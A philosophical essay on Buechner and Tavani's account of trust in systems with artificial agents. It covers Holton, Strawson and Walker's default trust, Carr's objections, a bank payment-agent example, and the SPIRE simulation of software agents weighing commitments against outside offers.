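# Buechner and Tavani on Trust in Systems with Artificial Agents

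## The 2011 paper and the problem of trusting a machine

Philosophers who write about trust usually treat it as a relation between people, in which one person depends on another and can be let down. In 2011 Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani published "Trust and multi-agent systems" in *Ethics and Information Technology*, a paper on what happens to this relation when people and software act together. They argued that research in artificial intelligence could help ethicists understand trust, because computer scientists had already built systems in which programs make commitments to one another and keep or break them. Buechner is a philosopher at Rutgers University-Newark and at the Saul Kripke Center of the City University of New York. Tavani, a philosopher who works on the ethics of computing, later extended the paper's ideas, both alone and with Buechner.

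Buechner and Tavani begin with the philosopher Richard Holton's 1994 account of trust, which draws on P. F. Strawson's work on resentment, and show why it is hard to apply to software. They then turn to the moral philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's idea of "default trust", the unreflective trust people have in familiar settings such as a subway. They finish with SPIRE, a computer-science experiment from 2002 in which software agents committed to a group task received outside job offers. Buechner (2013), in *Trust and Ecological Rationality in a Computing Context*, describes the pair's own definition of trust as a combination of the views of Strawson, Holton and Walker.

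### Artificial agents and multi-agent systems

The paper's definition of an artificial agent comes from a 2000 book by the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian and colleagues. An artificial agent is software that offers services to other agents and includes a description of those services that they can consult. It can act autonomously, describe how it decides what to do, and deal with other agents, human or artificial, cooperative or hostile. A robot that runs such software also counts. A multi-agent system is one in which several agents, human or artificial, act and affect one another.

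A program that makes financial transactions for its owner over the internet could fit this description. It offers a service that other programs can look up, it chooses transactions without asking the owner each time, and some of the parties it deals with may try to cheat it. A thermostat does not fit, because it does not deal with other agents and has no range of actions to choose from.

The definition doesn't mention consciousness, intention or responsibility. Scholars already disagreed about whether software can be a moral agent. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had argued in 2004 that artificial agents can be moral agents, Deborah Johnson had replied that they lack intentionality, and Kenneth Himma had asked for proof of several properties, including consciousness. Buechner and Tavani mention this dispute in an endnote and decline to enter it. They agree only with James Moor, who distinguished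 four levels at which machines can have an ethical impact, and they add that machines can have this impact even if nobody can hold them morally accountable. The paper's question about trust therefore concerns things that act and choose, whatever their moral standing.

### Relying on a shelf and trusting a friend

Someone who puts books on a shelf relies on the shelf to hold them. In Holton's sense, to rely on something happening is to plan on the supposition that it will, which one can do despite having doubts. If the shelf gives way, the owner of the books will be annoyed and may regret having bought it. Suppose the owner instead lends the books to a friend who has promised to keep them dry, and the friend leaves them out in the rain. Even if the damage is no worse, the owner can feel betrayed by the friend, while it would be odd to feel betrayed by the shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of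 Philosophy's entry *Trust* makes the same contrast with an alarm clock, which can disappoint the person who depends on it but cannot betray them. Annette Baier, whose 1986 article began much of the modern debate, used the possibility of betrayal to distinguish trust from mere reliance.

The distinction between trust and reliance does not simply separate people from objects, since one can also rely on a person without trusting them. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill but does not trust the victim. An employer who watches the staff's every move may rely on them heavily, but trusts them less the more closely he watches. A high degree of reliability therefore does not amount to trust. If a machine never failed, its user would have an excellent reason to rely on it, but might still only rely on it, as the owner of the books relies on a very good shelf. To say that people can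 *trust* artificial agents, in the sense that interested Buechner and Tavani, one has to find in that relation whatever distinguishes trusting a friend from relying on a shelf.

### Strawson's two attitudes

Holton looked for this extra element in an essay on free will, Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). Strawson wanted to reconcile philosophers who thought blame would be unjustified if determinism were true with those who defended blame as a useful way to regulate behaviour. He started from the feelings people ordinarily have in their dealings with each other, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt, which he called reactive attitudes. He thought these depend largely on what we believe about other people's attitudes towards us. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but only the contempt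 makes me resentful in the full sense. Resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference an action shows, over and above the injury.

Resentment can therefore be out of place, in two ways that Strawson distinguished. Some pleas, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", excuse the act. They show only that this injury was compatible with the regard we demand of people, and we may still resent the agent on other occasions. Other pleas, such as "He's only a child" or that the person is deranged, exempt the agent, because we stop seeing him as someone from whom we can demand goodwill in the ordinary way. Buechner applies the point about excuses to trust, writing that we are entitled to resentment if the person we trust fails to act as they should and the omission is not excusable.

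Strawson called the stance of someone involved with another person in this way the participant attitude. Someone who takes it can feel resentment and gratitude toward the other person and treats them as responsible. In the objective attitude, one sees the other person as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson added that we cannot quarrel or reason with someone we view wholly in this way, but can "at most pretend" to. He allowed that we can take an objective view of normal adults for a while, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of involvement, but he thought we cannot normally keep it up for long.

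### Holton's account of trust

On Holton's account, I trust you to do something when I rely on you to do it and, in doing so, take the participant attitude towards you. That attitude includes a readiness to feel betrayed if you don't do it and grateful if you do. Holton did not think that I must also believe you will do it, which is why a person can sometimes decide to trust. He gives the example of a climber who can take either a companion's hand or a rope and thinks them equally reliable. The climber may still have a reason to take the hand, because doing so is an act of trust that advances the relationship a little.

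The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections to Holton's account. Karen Jones points out that a trusted person may fail by accident, when it would be wrong to feel betrayed, and that Holton does not obviously explain what makes betrayal the right response in other cases. Katherine Hawley imagines a partner who has come to rely on her to cook dinner every night. He treats her as a responsible person throughout, but he need not be *trusting* her to cook, since he may know that she does not want it to become a matter of trust. Both objections suggest that the participant attitude is not enough for trust, but they do not dispute that it is necessary, which is the claim that makes trust in machines a problem.

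A third case, if it is one of real trust, does show that trust does not always include a readiness to feel betrayed. Parents may lend a teenager the car while half expecting the teenager to misuse it, hoping that the trust will make the teenager more responsible. Such parents are arguably not prone to feel betrayed. The example helps little with software, however, because the parents are still dealing with a person who they hope will learn to answer for his or her actions.

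### Why the account is hard to extend to software

The difficulty comes from putting the claims of Strawson and Holton together with the definition of an artificial agent:

1. To trust something is to rely on it with a readiness to feel betrayed by it.
2. Feeling betrayed, like resentment in general, is a response to how the other party regards us or meets its responsibilities to us, and not merely to a loss.
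3. Such a response is in place only if its target can have some regard for us, or can be responsible for failing us.
4. An artificial agent acts and chooses, but nothing in its being an artificial agent gives it a regard for anyone or makes it responsible.
5. So nothing in its being an artificial agent makes it a fit object of betrayal, and as far as the definition goes people can only rely on it.

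The argument is about when resentment is appropriate, so the fact that people shout at their computers does not refute it. Strawson himself separated the question of what causes reactive attitudes from the question of when they are reasonable, and a user who has calmed down will usually agree that the computer had no ill will. The user may be right to resent the programmer or the company that sold the software, but in that case the user trusted them rather than the machine, as one might trust the carpenter who put up a shelf.

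Strawson's exemptions make the position of software look worse. We suspend resentment towards a small child, but the child has feelings about us and will in time become answerable to us. A trading program seems to have no such feelings and no prospect of becoming answerable. Excuses also fit it badly, because to excuse someone is to say that they showed no lack of regard on this occasion, and there is little point in saying this of a program that could never show a lack of regard.

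Buechner (2020), in *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, illustrates a version of the objection with dough. We expect dough to rise in the oven, but we do not expect it *of* the dough, and resenting dough that stayed flat would be incoherent. The objection holds that our expectations of artificial agents are no different. Buechner's reply draws on Walker's default trust. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the paper's artificial agents, unlike dough, select courses of action and deal with hostile parties. The ability to choose makes an artificial agent more like the friend than the shelf is, but it does not make the agent responsible, since animals and infants also choose between courses of action without being responsible.

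Other accounts of trust share Holton's problem. According to Viehoff, the most prominent ones all start from trust between persons. They add an interpersonal attitude to reliance, such as an expectation of goodwill or a moral expectation, which makes reactive attitudes fitting when trust is violated. Lloyd Carr's *Trust* offers a less demanding definition, on which trust is a decision to expect an agent to do something, based on a belief that the agent is trustworthy in that respect. A patient can then trust a surgical robot even though, in Carr's view, the robot cannot have obligations. This definition avoids the argument by dropping its first premise, but it raises another difficulty. If the expectation is only a prediction, trust in the robot is hard to tell apart from well-founded reliance. If it is more than a prediction, Carr needs to explain what the patient may demand of a robot that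 has no obligations. He faces this second problem because he calls the expectation normative later in the same essay.

Strawson's own approach also leaves room for machines, because he explained responsibility through the attitudes and demands that people actually have in their dealings with each other, without first requiring a theory of free will. One could argue that the third premise requires too much of the target's inner life, and that the practice of holding an agent to a standard matters more than what the agent feels. Strawson's work supports this argument only in part, since all his examples of the practice depend on goodwill and its absence. Still, Buechner and Tavani go in this direction when they take up Walker, who describes trust in terms of what people expect of one another in a shared setting and says much less about motives.

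### The argument from fictional characters

Buechner and Tavani suggest, in their discussion of Walker, that people can have normative relations even to fictional characters, meaning that people can hold them to a standard. In an endnote that refers to Iris Murdoch's novel *The Black Prince* (1973), they say that they have no space to argue for this claim and that the metaphysics of fictional entities would allow a natural explanation of it.

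If the suggestion is right, it counts against the third premise. A character in a novel has no regard for the reader and cannot answer for anything, since the character does not exist, or at least not as a person with a mind. Yet a reader may condemn the character for deceiving a friend, and the condemnation can be appropriate or not, depending on how well the text supports it. So holding something to a standard would be appropriate in at least one case where the target has no mind. The lack of a mind would then not by itself rule out a normative relation to a machine.

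The example of the fictional character weakens the link between normative attitudes and minds, but it does not show that people can trust machines. The character has no mind in our world, but in the story he is a man with intentions and obligations, and the reader condemns the man in the story. A trading program need not have any such story around it. Its failures cost its owner money, and a complaint about them has to be about what the program is. Readers may also only make believe that they resent characters, in which case the analogy would support no more than the pretended quarrels that Strawson thought possible with people one views objectively. Trust also involves reliance, and a reader seldom has anything at stake in what a character does. Finally, the example does not supply standards to which one could properly hold software, or a reason to think that software can wrong somebody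 by falling short of them.

### What the paper leaves to others

In their 2011 paper, Buechner and Tavani mainly argue that ethicists can learn about trust from research on multi-agent systems. They leave the converse, that designers of such systems should read the philosophers, for a separate paper. Their thesis does not require that any program really trusts or deserves trust. An experimenter can vary the conditions under which agents keep their commitments and observe how the group is affected, and we may learn about commitment among people from the results even if the programs have no inner life.

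In a closing note, Buechner and Tavani describe the paper as the first of a series and leave to later papers the question of whether artificial agents can trust and be trusted. They also defer the question of how moral trust relates to epistemic trust, roughly the trust one places in others as sources of knowledge. Buechner takes a much bolder position in the later paper *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, which presents the model as covering trust between humans, between humans and artificial agents, and between artificial agents, and cites the 2011 paper as its source.

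## The five conditions and default trust in machines

Buechner and Tavani define trust as a relation between two parties, A and B. Kearns (2023), in *Contextual Trust*, gives the definition in a summary of the 2011 paper, and Buechner restates it in 2013 and again in *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*. A trusts B when five conditions hold:

1. A has a normative expectation that B will do a certain thing.
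2. B is responsible for doing it.
3. A has a disposition to expect, again normatively, that B will do it responsibly.
4. A's normative expectation can be mistaken.
5. Once the first four conditions hold, A develops a disposition to trust B.

To have a normative expectation of an agent is to think it ought to do something, so that resentment is appropriate if it fails without excuse. Suppose a woman goes on holiday and her neighbour has agreed to feed her cat. She predicts that he will come, and she also thinks he owes it to her. The model takes this idea of normative expectation from Strawson and Holton. Buechner adds that the normative expectation must not result from coercion.

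The neighbour must also be responsible for feeding the cat. If he never agreed to it because her message never reached him, she has no grounds for resentment. The requirement that he do it *responsibly* concerns how he does it. A neighbour who puts out a week's food on the first day has fed the cat, but not as she expected. Buechner takes responsible action to include dealing, as far as a person can, with obstacles that neither party foresaw. The possibility of error separates trust from certainty, since the neighbour may let her down. Finally, the disposition to trust makes the relation last. Without it, Buechner wrote in 2020, one would have to keep re-establishing that the other conditions still hold.

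Most of these conditions describe A's state of mind, but the responsibility condition requires something to be true of B. The woman can be wrong about whether her neighbour will come and still trust him. But if he never got the message, he is not responsible for feeding the cat, so she only thinks she trusts him to do it. In ordinary speech, we would still say she trusts him. The stricter condition matters for software because a user who falsely believes that a program is responsible does not meet it.

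### Predictive and normative expectations

A predictive expectation is the belief that someone or something will behave in a certain way. Buechner holds that predictive and normative expectations can each exist without the other. If a colleague comes twenty minutes late to every meeting, everyone predicts that she will be late for the next one, but nobody thinks she ought to be. They have a normative expectation that she come on time, even though they predict she won't.

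Walker allows for such cases. In a review of her 2006 book *Moral Repair*, Laitinen quotes her remark that we sometimes expect something of people while doubting that they will do it. Walker distinguishes confident trust from hopeful trust, which can survive plain evidence that somebody is unreliable. She writes, "Trust links reliance with responsibility," a sentence that Wilburn (2007) also quotes in another review of the book.

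The latecomer's colleagues expect punctuality of her, she is responsible for it, they would expect the same next week, and they may be wrong. Her case meets the first four conditions, yet few of her colleagues would say they trust her to be on time. Only the fifth condition, the disposition to trust, could exclude her case from the definition.

### Is the definition circular?

That makes the definition rely heavily on a condition that itself uses the word "trust". A reader who did not know what trust was could not learn from the list what A becomes disposed to do.

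Buechner discusses a related problem in 2013. He wants to add to the definition that A trusts B to deal with unforeseen obstacles, and he sees that the definition of trust would then mention trust. He replies that saving effort is a necessary feature of trust, and that the definition may mention trust where doing so saves effort. This is hard to accept, because a definition is circular if one must already understand the term it defines, whatever purpose the term serves there. In 2020 he answers a similar objection to his later conditions on self-trust by saying that the original five come first, which helps only if those five are sound.

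One repair, which Buechner and Tavani don't propose, is to define trust on a single occasion first. A trusts B on an occasion when the first four conditions hold and A also relies on B, in Holton's sense of planning on the supposition that B will act. The disposition to trust is then a tendency to do this again without rechecking. This is not circular, and it excludes the latecomer, since her colleagues don't plan on her being punctual. But it changes the definition by making reliance an explicit condition and using the disposition to mark lasting trust rather than trust in general. A traveller who asks a stranger to watch a suitcase for a minute can trust the stranger without forming a lasting disposition.

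### Walker's default trust

The cat's owner knows her neighbour and has an agreement with him, but people often trust others they don't know and have no agreement with. In *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, Buechner uses passengers on a subway platform to explain Walker's idea of default trust. Each expects the others to leave enough room that nobody is in danger near the edge. They have never met, but each knows what is normal there, and each knows that the others know it. They are "generic individuals" to one another, people who matter only as fellow passengers. This unreflective trust is default trust, and a setting in which it holds, such as the subway system, is a zone of default trust.

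The passengers could not list everything they expect of each other. Walker observes that someone walking down a street without concern takes indefinitely many norms for granted, and may notice a given one only when somebody breaks it. She is interested in human beings. Buechner and Tavani's main departure from her, as Kearns reports it, is to let the generic individual stand for a group or a non-human agent such as a computer network.

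Walker's other notion, diffuse default trust, is trust in an institution or system as a whole. Buechner's example is an airline with dismal service. A passenger may resent the airline without resenting any employee, known or unknown. Kearns gives a more specific case, in which the airline has sold one seat twice and turns a passenger away at the gate. The gate agent may have been polite and the engineers may have built the booking system to specification, which leaves the passenger no individual to resent. Walker explains that an airline is a "mode of organization" and more than a set of unnamed people. Its job is to enable whoever fills its roles to provide the service.

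Kearns says that Buechner and Tavani deny that trusting an airline is just trusting each of its employees, because people say they trust airlines and mean it. But people also say they trust bridges, so what they say can't settle the question. A passenger's resentment is better evidence, because the airline is an appropriate target for it even when every employee has behaved well.

### Carr's objections to default trust

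In *Trust: an analysis of some aspects* (2012), Lloyd Carr accepted the Buechner-Tavani definition for his purposes, describing trust as a voluntary disposition that meets certain normative conditions. But he also denied there that anyone should believe another agent is trustworthy merely because there is no evidence to the contrary. In his 2014 essay on kinds of trust, he raised three objections to the use of default trust. The replies below are not from Buechner or Tavani, though some use Walker's words.

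Carr first asks why trust rather than distrust should be the default. Many people live with violence, prejudice or poverty and cannot let their guard down. Carr suspects that only the privileged live in zones of default trust, though he grants that this is an empirical question.

The best reply is that Walker's definition does not imply that zones of default trust are common or large. *Trust in Future IT Environments* quotes her as saying that people in these zones do not believe they are "utterly protected". They know what to expect and from whom. Someone who distrusts the police may still leave a child with the woman next door without worrying, and that neighbour's household is a small zone of default trust. But knowing what to expect is not enough, since Walker also mentions ease and tolerable behaviour. A shopkeeper who knows which officers will demand a bribe has no default trust in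 them. Carr is therefore right that default trust is unevenly spread, and this applies to software too. A customer whose bank keeps blocking her legitimate payments may have no default trust in online payment, even if most other customers do.

Carr next objects that a default needs no justification, while Buechner and Tavani justify default trust as a fitting response to a safe environment. He gives the example of a lamp that has a motion sensor. If "off" is its default state, we need to explain only why it is on.

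Carr's lamp also suggests the answer. He says that "off" is the default because people want the light to signal movement. One can therefore justify having a default without justifying each instance of it. A passenger need not give reasons for trusting each stranger on the platform, but can have good reasons for being generally trusting there, such as years of orderly behaviour. If the behaviour changes, those reasons no longer hold and the default is no longer justified.

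The last objection concerns how default trust arises. Carr thinks it happens to a person automatically, whereas expecting something of an agent means applying a norm, which he thinks requires thought. He concludes that a normative expectation cannot be thoughtless.

Carr's objection confuses how an expectation arises with what it is an expectation of. Native speakers immediately notice that a sentence is ungrammatical, although most never decided to adopt the rule and many could not state it. Likewise, a passenger who is shoved on the platform is immediately indignant, which shows that she had expected better *of* the other person, even if she had never thought about it. The objection draws some of its strength from Carr's definition of trust as a decision, though he acknowledges in a note that Baier thinks it rarely is one. This reply shows only that people can have normative expectations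 without reflecting on them. It does not show that those expectations are appropriate, and a customer might, out of habit, apply to a machine expectations that made sense only of a clerk.

### An online payment

Financial transactions over the internet are Buechner's example of a zone of default trust that contains artificial agents. Suppose Ana buys a washing machine from an online shop. Her bank runs an artificial agent that compares each payment with the customer's past spending and approves it, blocks it or requires a code. No employee looks at the transaction.

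Ana expects the agent to approve her genuine payment, take the right amount once and stop impostors. This seems to be more than a prediction, because she would feel wronged by a double charge, not just unlucky. She would expect the same next month, and she expects the agent to take proper care as well as get the right result. An agent that approved her payment at random would not have acted as she expected. Her expectation can be mistaken, since the agent may block her or let a thief through. After some months without trouble, she stops checking her statement after every purchase, which is a sign of the disposition to trust. So four of the five conditions can plausibly hold. The remaining condition is that the agent be *responsible* for handling her payment properly.

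Ana probably never thinks about the agent. She has a bank account and knows what a normal payment looks like: a confirmation page, sometimes a code, then a receipt. Her trust begins as diffuse default trust in the bank and the payment system. Buechner claims that in such a zone trust "diffuses" to the artificial agents. Walker's description of an institution may explain how. If the bank's job is to enable whoever fills a role to perform it, and the bank gives a clerk's role to software, the customer's trust in whoever fills that role might pass to the software.

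The software's place inside the bank cannot by itself make such trust reasonable. Carr warns against arguing that Ana trusts the software because she trusts the whole it belongs to. This is the fallacy of division, which assumes that what is true of a whole is true of each part. The argument that Ana trusts the software because she trusts the bank and the bank trusts the software also fails, because trust is not transitive. Carr does not accuse Buechner and Tavani of either mistake. On his reading, their default trust spreads through a person's ease and safety in the zone. That may explain why Ana's trust spreads, but her feeling at ease is not evidence that the software deserves her trust.

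Carr's own account, which he calls context-based trust, is more selective. If a person trusts one agent to do something, and that agent depends on a second agent to do it, the trust extends to the second agent for that task. Ana's trust would then extend to the agent that approves payments, because her payment depends on it, but not to an unrelated program that writes the bank's advertisements.

In an earlier essay, Carr argues that to trust a person when much is at stake, we need evidence of something lasting in their character, or at least in their psychology. For a smart machine, he thinks a high statistical probability that past success will continue is enough, though the evidence should be stronger the more autonomy the machine has and the more there is to lose. Ana has little such evidence herself. Her attitude could still be reasonable because the bank tests the agent, an employee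 can reverse a wrong decision, the bank refunds fraudulent charges, and she would notice if something went wrong. These facts support confidence in the software, but most of them do so by way of the bank.

### Rising dough

A sceptic could object that Ana only predicts what the software will do, as one predicts that dough will rise. In *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, Buechner replies that a person in a default trust environment can have normative expectations of artificial agents as well as of unknown people, because trust in that environment diffuses to the agents. He leaves a detailed account of how this happens to another paper.

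The sceptic wants exactly this deferred description. Without it, the reply only asserts the disputed claim that normative expectations apply to software in zones of default trust. A bakery can also be a zone of default trust, since its customers know what is normal there and expect good bread of the bakery. If the loaves come out flat, they may resent the bakery, but they have no normative expectation of the dough, even though the bread depends on it. So something can be an essential part of a trusted institution without being subject to normative expectations itself.

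Still, the payment agent differs from dough, and not only because it chooses between actions. It applies a standard for telling genuine payments from fraudulent ones, so it can make mistakes, which dough cannot. This fits Carr's view that when we trust a machine, we hold it to norms of performance, not moral norms, and expect it to do the task, finish it and do it well. On his view, if a non-human agent falls short, the person who trusted it may be owed an explanation or a correction in how it functions, such as retraining. Ana's expectation of the software can be normative in this sense. But norms of performance also apply to a toaster, so they do not yet give her anything to resent.

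### Where the trust stops

One of the conditions is that B be responsible. In their 2011 endnote on moral agency, Buechner and Tavani did not insist that artificial agents are accountable. Kearns reports that the paper treats responsibility as an obstacle to extending the definition to machines, and gets around this by seeing artificial agents as "part of the environment" with which people form trusting relationships. By 2020, Buechner had stated outright that artificial agents can be responsible for doing what humans and other artificial agents normatively expect of them.

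The two positions are consistent if "responsible" means only that a task belongs to the agent, as when a program is responsible for sorting the mail. The payment agent easily meets the condition in that sense, but meeting it no longer makes resentment appropriate, as it did in the neighbour's case. If "responsible" means answerable for failure, resentment is still appropriate, but the 2011 endnote gives no reason to think that software meets the condition. The payment agent can therefore qualify only in the weaker sense, which does not distinguish trust from reliance on a good machine.

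Recent writers on medical AI make the same point. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that trusting someone creates an obligation, which an AI system cannot bear. If the system made a wrong diagnosis and the patient died, blaming it would be misguided, so talk of trusting it is like talk of trusting a natural phenomenon. Carr would reject the premise that trust by itself obliges anyone, since people can trust an accomplice to commit a murder, but the point about blame does not depend on that premise. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) draws a more constructive conclusion from a similar concern with responsibility, treating trust in AI as trust in the relationships that AI mediates, which indirectly connect a user to developers, deployers and lawmakers. On that view, Ana trusts the people and organisations behind the payment agent.

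Passengers resent airlines, which have no minds of their own, so a defender of the model could argue that lacking a mind shouldn't exclude software either. But an airline, unlike software, can answer for what it does. Its people can admit a fault in its name, change its rules and pay compensation from its funds, and courts can hold it to its promises. When the payment agent charges Ana twice, the bank does these things. Even if the agent sends the apology and issues the refund, it acts on the bank's behalf and with the bank's money.

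Suppose instead that a clerk had charged Ana twice, out of spite. She could resent the bank for employing him and also resent the clerk, who had his own duty to treat her honestly. Her trust in the bank had extended to a person who could betray it. With the payment agent, once she has complained to the bank and perhaps to the firm that built the software, there seems to be nobody left to resent. On the present evidence, she trusts only the institutions and relies on the software, and her trust in them makes that reliance reasonable. The five conditions leave room for trust in an artificial agent that could answer for its own decisions.

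## Commitment and trust between artificial agents in the SPIRE experiment

Ana's payment agent dealt with a person, but in SPIRE, the simulation that Buechner and Tavani discuss at the end of their paper, all the agents are programs. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002) explain how it works in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*. The name is short for SharedPlans Intention Reconciliation Experiments. Reconciling intentions means choosing between things one cannot do together. Much of the earlier research on cooperating programs had assumed that commitments were binding. Grosz and colleagues wanted agents that could occasionally break one. For example, a program that has agreed to back up some files might reasonably drop the job to help another system recover from a crash.

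### The team and its temptations

In most of the experiments, 60 artificial agents worked as one team for 52 simulated weeks, on a schedule modelled on that of a group of systems administrators. Each week had 40 time slots with 50 tasks in each, or about 33 tasks per agent per week. An agent earned between 5 and 100 units of income for each task it did.

Each week, randomly chosen agents also received outside offers. The number of offers was 30% of the number of tasks, or about ten per agent, and each offer clashed with a task the agent had already taken on. Offers paid between 100 and 195, so the lowest offer paid as much as the best-paid task. An agent that accepted an offer defaulted on its task. If another agent was free, it did the task and received the pay. Otherwise the task went undone. In both cases all members of the team shared a cost equally, and the cost was larger when there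 was no replacement.

Grosz and colleagues ran each experiment 30 times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They left out the first ten weeks of each run to give the agents time to build up different records.

### Two social-commitment policies

An agent that considered only this week's income would usually take the offer. Grosz and colleagues compared two social-commitment policies, rules that give an agent a reason to refuse by making its later income depend on whether it kept its commitments to the group.

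Under the ranking policy, every agent starts with a score of 0, which changes at the end of each week *w*:

s(w+1) = 0.5s(w) − d − 5D

Here *d* is the number of times the agent defaulted that week when a replacement was available, and *D* is the number of times it defaulted when there was none. If an agent with a score of 0 defaults twice with a replacement available and once without, its new score is 0 − 2 − 5 = −7. If it then keeps all its commitments for a week, its score recovers to −3.5. A central scheduler gives the ten most valuable tasks to the agent with the highest score, the next ten to the agent with the second highest, and so on, and assigns the remaining tasks at random.

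The effect of a score of −3.5 on an agent therefore depends on how the others have behaved. The agent has no access to their scores, only to its own position this week and last week. From these two positions it estimates how many others defaulted, and it assumes that the same number will default again.

The discount policy makes the penalty easier to predict. The scheduler assigns all tasks at random, but reduces the pay for ten of each agent's tasks according to that agent's record. Defaults now raise the score, by 1 with a replacement and 1.1 without one, and the score again halves each week. An agent that defaults two or three times every week reaches a score of about 5, which reduces its pay for the ten tasks to 0.52 of the normal amount. A second, milder reduction, usually of less than a fifth, then depends on the whole group's record. The curve that turns scores into pay is S-shaped,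 so an agent's first few defaults reduce its pay only slightly, as do further defaults once its record is very bad.

### Brownie points

Besides these external penalties, SPIRE agents could have what Grosz and colleagues call social consciousness, which they measured in "brownie points". These are an agent's own measure of how responsible a team member it has been. No other agent sees them, and they don't affect its pay.

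Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, give formulas for the points an agent gains or loses. An agent that refuses an offer gains points equal to the value of the offer divided by the value of the task. An agent that defaults loses the square of the task's value divided by the offer's value. An agent therefore gains most by giving up a valuable offer for a minor task, and loses most by abandoning an important task for a slightly better offer.

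To decide, the agent estimates its total income if it defaults and if it does not. Each estimate includes the immediate pay, any share of the group cost, and expected future income. A number δ between 0 and 1 determines how much the future counts. At δ = 0.4, all future weeks together count for two-thirds of next week's expected income, and at δ = 0.85 for more than five times that income. The agent divides both income estimates by the larger of the two, does the same with its brownie points, and combines the results:

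utility = (1 − b) × income + b × brownie points

The weight *b* says how socially conscious the agent is. It defaults if defaulting has the higher utility.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has 98 brownie points and receives an offer of 120 that clashes with a task worth 60. It expects a total income of 500 if it defaults on the task and 450 if it does not. Divided by the larger, these become 1 and 0.9. If it defaults, it would lose 60²/120 = 30 brownie points and have 68. If it keeps the commitment, it would gain 120/60 = 2 points and have 100. Divided by the larger, these become 0.68 and 1.

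| Weight on brownie points | Utility of defaulting | Utility of keeping the commitment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.968 | 0.910 | default |
| 0.3 | 0.904 | 0.930 | keep |

The offer and the penalties are the same in both rows. Only the agent's concern for its own record differs, and its choice switches when that concern has a weight of about 0.24.

### What the simulations found

Grosz and colleagues first looked for the settings that gave the highest average individual income when all agents in the team were alike. These were δ = 0.4 and a brownie-point weight of 0.1 under the ranking policy, and δ = 0.85 and no brownie points under the discount policy. Agents that gave less weight to the future or the group defaulted so often that the shared costs outweighed their gains, while agents that gave more weight to them refused too many good offers. Under both policies, then, average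 income was highest when agents sometimes broke their commitments. Glass and Grosz found something similar in a team of 12, whose total income peaked when brownie points made up about 30% of an agent's utility. With a much higher weight, agents turned down offers that would have more than covered the cost to the group.

Agents under the discount policy defaulted less and earned more from group tasks, while agents under the ranking policy had somewhat higher individual incomes. The comparison of individual incomes is not quite fair, because part of the discount reflected the group's reputation with outsiders, which had no equivalent under the ranking policy. The discount policy also worked better when more offers tempted agents to default. As the number of offers rose from 10% to 75% of the number of tasks, the share of offers for which no replacement was free rose from almost nothing to 48%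 under the ranking policy, but only to about 6% under the discount policy. Individual income fell under the ranking policy once offers reached 50%, but kept rising slightly under the discount policy.

In other experiments, Grosz and colleagues mixed more responsible agents with less responsible ones, which either had no brownie points or gave less weight to the future. The less responsible agents earned slightly more than their teammates, but a team made up entirely of them earned less per member than a team of responsible agents. This free-rider effect arises because an agent keeps all the income from an outside offer but pays only a sixtieth of the cost to the team. Grosz and colleagues had expected the effect to disappear at a moderate rate of offers, but it did not.

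The SPIRE researchers concluded that designers would have little incentive to build less responsible agents because the gains were so small. That is true of a designer who also cares about the team, but one who cares only about a single agent's income would still take a small gain. The experiments also tested only one lower value for the weight on the future under each policy. The researchers' earlier work had shown that a ranking can become less effective. When the responsible agents almost never defaulted, the others were always at the bottom, so they had less reason to behave well and defaulted more as the responsible majority grew.

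### What Buechner and Tavani take from SPIRE

Buechner and Tavani value the experiment mainly for its method. In an endnote, they distinguish parameters that belong to an agent, such as its social consciousness, from those that belong to its environment, such as the number of job offers it receives. In human life the two are hard to separate. An employee who has never left a project for a better job may be loyal or may have lacked offers. In SPIRE, an experimenter can hold the offers fixed and change only the weight an agent gives to brownie points to find out how much that trait contributes to keeping commitments.

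Buechner and Tavani also hold that a simulation this abstract isolates what constitutes a notion such as commitment, and that studying the notion there therefore does not confuse two different things that merely share some features.

Varying the parts of commitment one at a time is a sound method, but its results are less general than the endnote might suggest, because the effect of each part depends on the environment. The mistaken prediction about free riders illustrates this. In preliminary tests, Grosz and colleagues had lowered the number of offers but kept settings for δ and brownie points that they had tuned for a high number. The responsible agents did better, apparently because their settings happened to suit the new conditions. Once the experimenters tuned the settings for the lower number, free riders did better again.

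### Norms or incentives?

Even a perfect model of commitment would not be a model of trust, since somebody can keep a commitment to people who do not trust them. On the Buechner-Tavani model, trust also requires the trusting party to have a normative expectation. In *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, Buechner says that artificial agents can have normative attitudes towards one another. SPIRE would support this claim if its scores and penalties modelled such attitudes.

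There is some reason to think they do. Grosz and colleagues call the policies social norms and say the ranking policy reflects the idea that teams entrust their most valuable tasks to the members who have been most responsible. A default in SPIRE also counts as a failure, not just an event, because it lowers the agent's standing.

But it is hard to find an agent in the simulation that trusts another. The scheduler assigns tasks by a fixed rule, and no agent ever decides whether to depend on another. Under the ranking policy, agents form expectations about each other, but these are predictions of how many will default. If more default than expected, an agent pays its share of the cost and revises its estimate. One could reply that passengers on a subway platform do not choose whom to trust either, and that SPIRE agents are generic individuals to one another in Walker's sense. But the passengers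 expect something *of* each other and are indignant when someone shoves them, whereas the SPIRE agents only predict how many others will default.

The penalties also work more like prices than blame, since SPIRE agents default whenever the offer is worth it. A reader can likewise treat a library fine as the charge for keeping a book another week rather than as a reproach. The score depends on whether a replacement was free, not on why the agent left, so an agent that left to deal with an emergency loses as much as one that left for a little extra money. Brownie points come closer to allowing for excuses, because an agent loses fewer of them when it defaults for something valuable. Glass and Grosz compare missing work to care for a sick relative with missing it for a baseball game. But the formula reflects this difference only if caring for the relative has the higher value, and it would treat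 a high-value bribe the same way.

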